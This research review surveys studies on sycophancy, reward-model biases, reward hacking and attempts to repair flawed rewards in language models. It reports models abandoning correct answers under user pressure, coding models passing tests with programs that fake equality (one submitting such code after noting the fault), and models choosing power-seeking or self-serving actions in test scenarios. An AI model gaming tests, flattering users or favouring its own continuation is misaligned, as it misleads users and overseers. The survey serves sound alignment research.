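Another study found that a model's confidence barely predicts which answers it will change. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. After a model answered, the researchers showed it a block of text that repeated "The answer is X" six times, with no indication of who was speaking, and asked again. X was the wrong option to which the model had assigned the highest probability. Of the answers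 that were initially correct, 66.5% changed to a wrong one, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked the model to check its answer.

They then measured how well a model's initial confidence predicted which answers would change. The median AUROC was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, though it ranged from below chance to about 0.9 across combinations of model and dataset. Even when the initial confidence was above 99%, between 52% and 70% of answers changed. An answer at 99% leads every rival by at least 4.6, which was Canberra's lead over Sydney, so six anonymous lines were enough to overcome a lead of that size in most of these cases.

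Confidence is such a poor predictor, with an AUROC of 0.62, because the push varied greatly from question to question or was stronger on the firmer answers. If every answer received the same push, however large, the few that survived would be the ones with the largest leads, and the AUROC would be close to 1. If pushes and leads were independent and normally distributed, the pushes would have to vary between three and four times as much as the leads to produce a value of 0.62. Yao and colleagues found that the average push was similar across levels of certainty, but each average covered a fifth of the questions, and pushes could still vary this much within each fifth.

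No user objected in Hu and Qu's study, so it didn't test sycophancy in the usual sense. Their results suggest that the models treated the inserted text as evidence. Attributing the text to an expert panel raised the rate of harmful changes to 79.4%, and in a separate test on two of the models, calling it an unrelated random string roughly halved the rate. Confidence also had some effect, with a rate of 77.3% among answers that started below 90% confidence. The study is still a clear counterexample to the view that high confidence reliably protects an answer in a tuned model of this size.

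### Does the base model predict which answers will fall?

The best evidence on the thesis would link the base model's uncertainty to the released model's later behavior. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* comes closest. It covers 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, from 30 open model lineages, and 504 of these checkpoints are from pretraining. The researchers used the same kind of moral accounts as Huang and Zhang, but wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. They did this for each verdict in turn and compared the effect of an opposing opinion with that of a neutral remark.

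In most lineages, checkpoints changed their answers under user pressure well before post-training. During the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the flip rate by 24 points at the end of the first stage and by 59 points 2,000 steps into the next, when developers had added instruction-style data. K2-Horizon 3.7B changed its answers under pressure from its earliest available checkpoint, while Apertus v1 8B did not until SFT. Post-training then changed this effect by a median of 11 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Developers now often include instructions and dialogues in late pretraining, so a recent base model may already have learned some assistant behavior.

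That finding seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly kept their answers under a bare objection. The number of options probably explains part of the difference. When the only verdicts are "wrong" and "acceptable", rejecting one amounts to naming the other, whereas rejecting one of four answers leaves three possibilities. Yao and colleagues' base models also changed their answers more often on the one dataset with two options. Models may also abandon a planted verdict more easily because they might never have favored it.

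The results for individual accounts are more informative. For each account, the researchers measured how much the opposing opinion raised the log-odds that the model would abandon the planted verdict. This push is a change in log-odds, so it can be as large when the model is firm about an account as when it is undecided. They then tried to predict a released model's pushes from those of its earlier checkpoints.

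The size of these pushes can differ greatly between models trained from the same base. Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model, both trained from Llama 3.1 8B, were tested on an account of someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Meta's model was undecided before the user disagreed, yet its probability of abandoning the planted verdict rose only from 49% to 60%, a push of about 0.4 in log-odds. Hermes-3 held the verdict more firmly at first, but its probability of abandoning it rose from 12% to 94%, a push of about 4.7.

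Across all 240 accounts, the base model's pushes did little to help predict the released model's. The researchers first predicted the released model's pushes from how an earlier checkpoint responded without pressure, then added that checkpoint's pushes and measured how much of the remaining error disappeared. Adding the base model's pushes removed a median of 3% of the remaining error across 29 lineages, and at most 31%. For Tülu 3 8B, adding the pushes of its own DPO checkpoint removed 85%, while adding those of Meta's Instruct model, which was trained from the same base, removed 19%. Where a released model is vulnerable therefore depends much more on its own post-training than on how the base model responds to pressure.

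This result is less damaging to the thesis than it may seem, because the first step of the calculation already controls for much of the base model's uncertainty. The responses without pressure include how likely the checkpoint is to give each verdict after a neutral remark or no remark, which is close to what the thesis says should matter. In the three lineages with reported figures, those responses alone explained as much as 30% to 45% of the variation in the released model's pushes at some pretraining checkpoints. So an early model's behavior on neutral prompts partly predicts where the released model will be vulnerable. But the regression doesn't show whether the accounts the base model was uncertain about received the larger pushes, and the same responses also reflect a general preference for one verdict and a willingness to stick with whatever the assistant has said.

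The results were different for five 7B models that the OLMo-3 developers released, which were trained by reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO. In a plain transcript format, the base model's pushes removed 33% to 94% of the remaining error for these models. The figure was highest for the models trained on mathematics and code and lowest for the one trained to follow instructions. This makes sense if training on mathematics does little to change how a model responds to opinions. With a chat template the range was 5% to 76%, so the base model's influence also depends on how the conversation is formatted.

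The study also included 240 true or false factual claims. If a model's knowledge supported the planted answer when it was correct, the user's opinion should have influenced the model less than when the planted answer was wrong. In seven of ten released models, the opinion had slightly more influence when the planted answer was correct. Tülu 3 70B, one of the exceptions, was moved less than half as much by the user's opinion when the planted answer was correct as when it was wrong.

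### Whose certainty?

Apart from this work on checkpoints, the studies sort answers by the certainty of the model under pressure. This is usually a released model, whose certainty post-training has already changed. Suppose an answer has a lead of 1 in the base model and 8 after post-training, and user pressure then cuts the lead by 4. The answer survives, and a study of the released model would classify it as certain, even though it was uncertain in the base model and survived only because of post-training. Post-training can also shrink a large lead so much that the answer changes under pressure. The study would then classify the original answer as uncertain, even though the base model was certain of it.

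Preference optimization also acts on the lead the correct answer still has after the user makes a claim. If the base model favors the correct answer by 3 and the user's claim reduces that lead by 2, a shift of more than 1 toward agreement makes the wrong answer the favorite.

Yao and colleagues have nearly everything needed for a direct test, because every model in a lineage answered the same questions with the same options in the same order. They could sort the questions by how much more likely the base model is to choose the correct answer than the suggested wrong one, both with and without the user's claim, and plot how often each later stage adopts the wrong answer in conversation. If the base model's knowledge protects an answer, later stages should abandon it less often as this gap grows. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints on the same plot would show whether preference optimization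 increases agreement with the user mainly where the base model was unsure, or everywhere. Outside researchers can't run this test on the commercial models because they don't have access to the base models.

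## Which reward flaws knowledge can counter

A model's knowledge can counter a flaw in the reward only when the model has to give a wrong answer to get the reward. For example, if the reward favors agreement and the user insists that Sydney is Australia's capital, the model has to agree with a false claim to score well. Knowledge doesn't counter a reward that favors length too much, because a longer answer can still be correct.

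| What the reward overpays | Does collecting it require a wrong answer? | What knowledge can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a false claim | Yes | Oppose it |
| An option's place in a list | Yes, if the right option is elsewhere | Oppose it |
| Length, bullet points, jargon or a house style | No | Nothing directly |
| Praise for the user | No | Nothing directly |
| Vague claims | No, leaving out details is enough | Nothing directly |
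| A confident tone | No | Reduce the number of confident errors |

Suppose a flawed reward teaches two models to sound certain about everything. If one model is right 60% of the time and the other 95%, the first will be confidently wrong on 40% of questions and the second on 5%. The second model does less harm because it knows more, but both have learned the flaw to the same degree.

A flaw in how the reward treats style can also accidentally change which answers a model gives. If a model's wrong answers to a question tend to be shorter than its right ones, a reward for brevity favors the wrong ones. If the model always gets the question right, there are no wrong answers to favor, so its knowledge limits the harm to accuracy even though its answers still get shorter.

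Base models are often uncertain about length and tone. A reward flaw that affects style can therefore change behavior exactly where the pretrained model is uncertain, while the model's knowledge gives no protection against it.

### How often rewards favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. They generated 128 responses to each prompt, 64 with a system prompt that asked for agreement and 64 with one that asked for correction. They scored the responses with three open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreement scored higher on average than correction for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar rates across reward models and datasets.

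On the remaining prompts the reward was higher for correction, so optimization there should make a model less sycophantic. The overall effect depends on the size of the gaps and on how often the model would agree without training. That frequency can't be measured from a forced 64/64 split. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment, and they warn that the agreeing responses may have scored well because of their encouraging style. Also, not every prompt contains a falsehood, since one asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

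In their best-of-N experiments, the sign of the gap predicted whether agreement would rise or fall, even though a different model, an SFT version of Llama 3, generated the responses. The sign therefore doesn't seem to depend much on which model generates the responses. But they didn't sort prompts by the model's confidence, so the test supports the predicted direction of change but doesn't show that confident answers change less.

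The paper traces the gap to the raters. If a reward model reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly, it gives agreement a higher average reward than correction when the log-odds of raters choosing agreement are positive on average across pairs. Raters can choose agreement most of the time even when this average is negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction.

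Raters may favor agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. In the second case, the reward is least accurate on widespread misconceptions, and a model can counter the error only with knowledge the raters lack.

Reward models can also favor a user's wrong answer even when they can identify the right one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, keeping only the questions on which each model scored the correct option highest without any suggestion from the user, and then added a suggestion.

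| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI, from Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

Because of how the questions were selected, the first column would be 0% and the second 100% without a suggestion. DeBERTa, the oldest and weakest of the five, scored about the same in both, so the suggestion seems to have disrupted its scores more than it moved them toward the user. The AllenAI model did follow the user.

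The two Skywork models built on Qwen3 were trained the same way, and the larger one favored wrong suggestions much less often. This is some evidence that knowledge can improve the reward itself. However, the Skywork and AllenAI models built on Llama 3.1 8B differ even more on this measure, so the reward model's training matters at least as much.

### Length, tone and style

Fein and colleagues compared wrong solutions to grade-school math problems with correct ones of similar length, about 180 words, and with correct ones padded to about 480. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions were similar in length, but it usually picked the padded correct solution over the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage wordiness, made the opposite error and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

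All five reward models favored a confident tone. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge. An answer's position among the options changed the results by 2% to 28%. Rewards also correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

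In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate such features by having GPT-4o rewrite responses to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like while keeping the rest the same. They compared the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges with the majority vote of three people.

A strong preference was not always a flaw. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

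The training data partly explains this. When only one of two responses used a list, raters chose that response 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned modest preferences like these into strong ones.

"Sycophancy" in this study mostly means flattery, such as telling users how insightful their question is. The questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, so a model could flatter the user without contradicting any fact it knew. The language-model judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges could make this flaw worse.

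### Flaws attached to good answers

A bias can enter the reward even if no rater likes it. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it wrote either a good answer containing the word "AI" or a poor answer without it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred response contained "AI" in 41.2% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.12%. The results were similar with human raters, at 36% and 1.3%.

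When two responses differed in little else, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a preference label doesn't record the reason for the choice, and the reward model trained on these labels scored the response with "AI" higher in 77% of such matched pairs. Training with DPO or with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the share of responses containing the word from 19% to 100%. Best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60%.

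Replacing the reward model with any of four outside ones didn't solve the problem. In matched pairs, all four gave lower scores to answers containing the word, but they still increased its use under best-of-N because the generating model's good answers contained it. When Hahm and colleagues trained a version whose answers were equally good with and without the word, its use didn't rise. When answers with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 still tripled its use, from 11% to 33%. The same method amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and statements in favor of self-preservation.

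Knowledge of the world gives a model no reason to leave out the word "AI". General ability might help if it let the model write equally good answers without the bias. The researchers deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training.

A related effect does occur in a real training pipeline. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The model's developers had built half of its DPO data by pairing a preferred response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. On 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at first, DPO raised from 12% to 32% the share of answers it abandoned when challenged.

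Only 11 examples in the data contained a user's factual correction, and none showed a model giving up a right answer. However, Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo-3 apparently learned this difference through DPO. When Blank and colleagues trained on only pairs of these two models' responses, the rate of abandoning correct answers was 35%. It was 0.6% when they swapped the labels to prefer the smaller model's responses. SFT on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in that rate.

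Filtering out suspicious examples barely helped, because the signal was spread across the whole dataset. So a developer could reward agreement even if no rater favored it and an inspector would flag none of the examples.

### The same fact under two prompts

Shapira and colleagues conclude that agreement hardly rises in a confident model. This holds only if the model's confidence doesn't depend on the user's stance, a condition that is hard to meet. Asking the model a neutral question can't test whether the condition is met, because the p in p(1−p) is the probability that the model agrees after the user has taken a position.

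One of their prompts is "Can muscle turn into fat if you don't exercise?", and the correct answer is no. In the version with a stance, the user adds that they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. Suppose the reference model outputs yes to the neutral question 1% of the time, the user's guess adds 3 to the log-odds of yes, and preference optimization adds a tilt of 2.

| | Neutral question | Question with the user's guess |
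|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "yes" before training | −4.6 | −1.6 |
| Probability of "yes" before training | 1% | 17% |
| p(1−p) | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Probability of "yes" after a tilt of 2 | 7% | 60% |

The model would tell most users who guessed yes that they are correct, because the user's push and the tilt add up to 5, slightly more than the correct answer's lead of 4.6 on the neutral question. Someone using the neutral probability would instead predict that the model still answers correctly 93% of the time. (The last entry in the neutral column is hypothetical, since a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with.) To keep agreement below 5%, the model would have to answer the neutral question correctly about 99.96% of the time.

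A base model can be certain of the fact about muscle and still fail this condition. It predicts what the next speaker will say, and in ordinary text people often go along with a friend's mistake, so the model may be uncertain whether the reply will correct the user.

Researchers can test for independence by asking each question with and without the user's belief. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only if the model would have answered differently without that belief. Independence is rare by this standard, since even the base models that Yao and colleagues tested deferred to claims in the prompt. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared matched questions in three models and found that a user's false belief left the share of correct answers nearly unchanged in only one setting, Doubao with reasoning turned on.

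Evidence from inside the models is mixed on whether a wrong claim leaves their knowledge intact. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Wang et al. that traced sycophancy to late layers overriding a correct answer already represented earlier in the network. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Joswin et al. in which the correct answer became harder to read from the hidden layers as the source of the wrong claim became more authoritative, so the claim seems to disturb the representation itself.

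A more capable model is not necessarily closer to independence, either. Qwen3-32B surely has more knowledge than Qwen3-0.6B, but it gave in far more often on questions that both had answered correctly.

### Repairing the reward

Developers can also try to remove a flaw from the reward. For agreement, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing it. If m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(s·r) over agreeing and correcting responses, the tilt toward agreement is ln(m₁/m₀). Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies m₁ by e^(−sλ), which lowers the tilt by sλ. The tilt is then zero when

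λ = (1/s) · ln(m₁/m₀)

If the tilt was already negative, no penalty is needed. The paper's Theorem 6 proves that, among policies that agree no more often than the reference model, this correction gives the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. It leaves relative probabilities unchanged among agreeing responses and among correcting ones, so it preserves the reward's other effects within each group.

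In the muscle example, with s = 10, the penalty is 0.2 and the probability of a wrong "yes" stays at 17%. It doesn't fall to 1%, because the penalty cancels only what preference optimization adds, not the reference model's own deference.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt takes a lot of computation, so the paper also proposes a single penalty that holds average agreement constant. This gives weaker protection. If two prompts both start at 50% agreement and have tilts of +2 and −2, the average doesn't change and the penalty is zero, but agreement on the first prompt rises to 88%.

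To apply the penalty, the developer must also detect whether the user's claim is false and whether the response endorses it. Detecting a false claim requires someone to know the answer, so the penalty is hardest to apply where raters share the user's mistake. Endorsement is difficult to detect when a response agrees only by implication or through selective framing.

Even a good detector limits what the penalty can achieve. Suppose it misses a tenth of agreeing responses, and these earn the same rewards as the others. However large the penalty, m₁ can't fall below a tenth of its original value, so the tilt falls by at most ln 10, or 2.3. If the tilt started at 6, the wrong answer about muscle would still rise from 17% to 89%, entirely in forms the detector misses. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* also reports a concern that researchers typically score sycophancy with automated judges that nobody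 has validated against human perception.

Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward built from separately weighted written criteria. The learned weight for sycophancy was positive, even though the preferences came from a model following a constitution that discourages sycophancy. Penalizing it made three models less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on kinds of text left out of training.

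Fein and colleagues tried a simpler repair, removing the direction in a reward model's activations that separates, for example, hedged from unhedged answers. This reduced the errors from length, hedging and answer order with little loss of overall accuracy. Afterward, the reward models favored direct answers where they had ranked the options correctly and hedged answers where they hadn't. The method failed for agreement because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. They found house style similarly hard to remove. So agreement, which knowledge can counter, is harder to remove from the reward than several flaws that knowledge can't counter.

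Retraining on corrected examples gave a similar pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose from 41% to 44% for sycophancy. The models had already favored sycophancy less than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

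Fixing one flaw in a reward can also create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a length penalty. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so it had probably kept the knowledge. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty led to wrong answers even though it didn't reward them.

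Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a repair fixed a flaw in the reward or moved it, because the new flaw may appear only in what the model writes after training. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none was published with the evidence needed to tell. They recommend optimizing at least two models against the repaired reward and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in the results.

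In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues showed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* how such a repair can fail during training. They trained a Qwen3.5 model to act as a clinical counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark climbed to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies opened with "Okay". In a parallel experiment on fiction, almost every story contained the word "galactic". Medical or literary knowledge would not rule out these habits.

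The researchers then listed the habits that had earned undeserved reward in counseling, built about 15,000 preference pairs to penalize them, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out preferences barely changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained the counselor against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the habits behind the decline were mostly new.

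Penalties added during training worked better. Every five steps, a second language model searched highly rewarded replies for suspicious patterns and wrote a penalty for any it found. A third model checked each new reply against the list of penalties. With the original reward model, the counselor finished at 3.80 instead of 3.37. The method can penalize a habit only after it has appeared in several replies, and it relies on language models to detect the problem.

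## Experiments that strengthen or alter the base model

The most direct way to test whether knowledge protects a model from a flawed reward is to change which facts a base model is trained on and keep the reward the same. A researcher could train two copies of one base model on documents about different sets of obscure facts. Both copies would then go through the same SFT, followed by preference optimization with a reward that favors agreeing with the user, on prompts where users get facts from both sets wrong. Each copy would serve as a control for the other on the facts it wasn't trained on. Comparing the log-odds of agreement before and after preference optimization would show whether knowledge reduces the shift toward agreement or only makes correct answers more likely beforehand.

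Nobody appears to have published this experiment as of December 2026, though a version may exist under another description. The closest existing experiments vary the amount of pretraining, the size of the model or the content of the pretraining text.

### Identical rewards for two checkpoints

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B with the same rewards. One came from the end of the main pretraining run. The other had seen 5 billion more tokens in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text. Each checkpoint wrote answers to math problems, and the researchers rewarded the answers at random. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, 16 times each. The last column converts the change in average accuracy to log-odds.

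| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Best run | Average gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.2 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% | 0.8 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% | 0.9 |

The later checkpoint gained several times as many percentage points from the same training, and Mao and colleagues conclude that the model's state matters as well as the quality of the answers it trains on. But the average gains were nearly equal in log-odds, so most of the difference in the averages could come from the checkpoints' different starting accuracies. The best runs are harder to explain by starting accuracy. In a related test that rewarded correct answers, two checkpoints that both started at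 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, so they differed in something that accuracy didn't measure.

A random reward doesn't favor any particular mistake, so the experiment didn't test whether either checkpoint would resist learning one. The midtraining text also included task-focused material, which may have taught the later checkpoint both more mathematics and how to lay out a solution.

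Other experiments compare different model families under the same bad rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that even rewards for incorrect answers raised the Qwen model's accuracy, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same for Qwen3-8B.

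In these results, the Qwen model seems to have kept its knowledge even when training rewarded wrong answers, and it may have memorized the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. On problems the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that the Qwen base model's starting score understated its ability, so part of the improvement may come from learning the expected format. Researchers still disagree about what caused the improvement.

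The range of prompts matters too. Clay and colleagues reproduced Qwen's gains with a narrow set of mathematics prompts. When they used a broad set, random rewards gradually erased what OLMo models had learned. The loss began later in the SFT model than in the base model, and later still in the DPO model, so some of the resistance to it came from post-training.

Even when the reward is right more often than wrong, the results depend heavily on the starting model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% under clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%. The two models differ in far more than knowledge, so the comparison can't show why Qwen lost so little accuracy.

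### Larger models under user pressure

Researchers often use model size as a proxy for knowledge, since larger models usually know more. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the right answer and a plausible wrong one, and the prompt included an endorsement of the wrong one, ranging from a hesitant user's to an expert's. They kept only questions on which the model favored the right answer without pressure and also produced it in at least one of 20 free-form attempts. Like Yao and colleagues in their study of user pressure, they separated how strongly the model favored the right answer without pressure from how much the pressure shifted that preference.

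The table compares the largest and smallest models in each family, using median changes in log-odds.

| | Change in lead with size | Change in push with size | Do larger models flip less often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | +2.9 | +0.9 | No clear trend |
| Instruction-tuned models | +7.7 | −1.4 | Yes |

Larger base models favored the truth more strongly than smaller ones but also reacted somewhat more to pressure. They usually still favored the truth by a wider margin after the pressure, but this changed few of their final answers. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones favored the truth more strongly and reacted less to pressure. Resistance to pressure therefore increased with size mainly after post-training, which makes it hard to attribute to the base model's knowledge alone.

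Instruction tuning lowered the overall flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same questions. It made 17 of 23 base models more robust under the most damaging kind of pressure. Five of the six models it made less robust had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

The median lead rose by 10.75 with instruction tuning, but sharpening accounts for part of that. Sharpening multiplies leads and pushes by the same factor, so it can't prevent a flip. For example, if the lead is 2 and the push is 3, sharpening by a factor of 4 makes them 8 and 12, and the model still changes its answer. De Marez and colleagues therefore divided both the lead and the push by the spread of each model's leads. The lead was still 1.1 standard deviations larger after tuning, while the push showed no reliable change, so tuning did give the models some protection against flips.

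The researchers warn that training a model to be less overconfident could remove this protection. That could happen if the training shrinks the leads more than the pushes. Raising the temperature shrinks both equally, so it wouldn't remove the protection.

In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 MMLU questions with remarks a student might make, such as asking whether a particular answer is right. When the student mentioned wrong answers, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points, while the full-size models' accuracy fell much less. Across all remarks, including those that mentioned the right answer, GPT-4.1-nano switched to a mentioned option on 18.8% of questions, GPT-4.1 on 6.2% and GPT-4o on 4.4%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o both scored 84% without a remark, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 switched more often.

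*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that larger PaLM models sided with users more often, but that result comes from questions on topics such as politics, which have no correct answer that could contradict the user. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes greater sycophancy in larger models to their skill at inferring what a user believes. If that is right, a larger model can have a larger lead on facts and also be more likely to follow the user.

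### Larger models under a flawed reward

Two papers from 2022 studied how training on the same flawed reward affects models of different sizes, which tests of finished models can't show. Pan and colleagues found that more capable reinforcement learning agents often exploited a flawed reward more, scoring higher on it while doing worse at the intended task. Gao and colleagues optimized language models of different sizes against a learned reward. The larger model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize noticeably more.

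Newer experiments also disagree. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied user pressure) trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The reward strongly favored refusal and ignored whether answers were right. A much larger model then judged how many responses were reward hacking, meaning they earned reward without doing the task. The rate was 42.6% for the model with 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

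This is some of the best evidence that stronger models resist a flawed reward, since the reward was the same at every size. But the largest model still gave worse responses than the SFT baseline in 54.9% of comparisons. A better reward, which also checked responses against reference answers, cut the smallest model's rate to 25.5% and the largest model's to 11.9%. Under the first reward, adding ambiguous examples raised hacking by 5 to 6 points in the two smallest models. This fits the location claim, though the researchers defined ambiguity by the examples and not by the model's uncertainty.

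When training gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted a point for anything else, larger models had almost no advantage over smaller ones under GRPO. Hacking rates stayed between 48% and 53% at every size tested. Under DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, so the training algorithm also affects how much size helps.

*SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar trend among coding agents. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weak models did worse on hidden ones. That gap may partly reflect ability, because a weak model can write brittle code that passes the visible tests without exploiting them.

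Greater ability can also help a model exploit a reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests a program could trick, for instance by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. In the main run, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on complete tests peaked at 49%, then fell to 12%.

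The model's ability to judge whether a solution was correct improved before hacking became common. In one late example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the program faked equality without sorting the list as the problem required, then submitted it anyway. Recognizing the error didn't prevent it, because training rewarded the model for passing the tests.

These studies can reach opposite results because larger models have both more knowledge and more skill. Their knowledge gives correct answers a larger lead, but their skill lets them produce exploits that smaller models can't. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a model too weak to trigger an error in the reward can't learn to exploit it. Any model can exploit a reward by refusing a question, whereas tricking a test takes some programming ability. This may explain why hacking declined with size in the image experiment and why larger models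 looked more dangerous in the coding one.

How often a model uses an exploit at the start of training also matters when the exploit requires no skill. In arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, a reward that wrongly accepted responses containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A reward that wrongly accepted responses opening with "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start of training, multiplied by the reward advantage the trigger gave.

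Post-training makes released models even harder to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from their reward-hacking rates, because training, prompts and tasks also vary. It cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time.

### Changing the pretraining text

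Researchers can alter a base model without changing its size by changing its pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. About 1% of one model's text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, while another model's text had a similar share in which they behave badly. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

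The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the model trained on bad examples 51%, and the model trained on good examples 9%. The good examples still reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on scenarios that the researchers had written no documents about. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth or hundredth of base training also worked.

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The gap was 2.1 in log-odds before post-training and 1.7 after, although the two measurements used different prompts. Much of the effect survived, but little in post-training worked against it, because the safety examples were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language, while the scenarios were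 about deception and power-seeking.

A stronger tendency in the base model doesn't necessarily remain stronger after post-training. Training on the bad examples produced the most misaligned base model, but after post-training that model chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target, and they cite other work from 2025 in which toxic pretraining text led to safer models.

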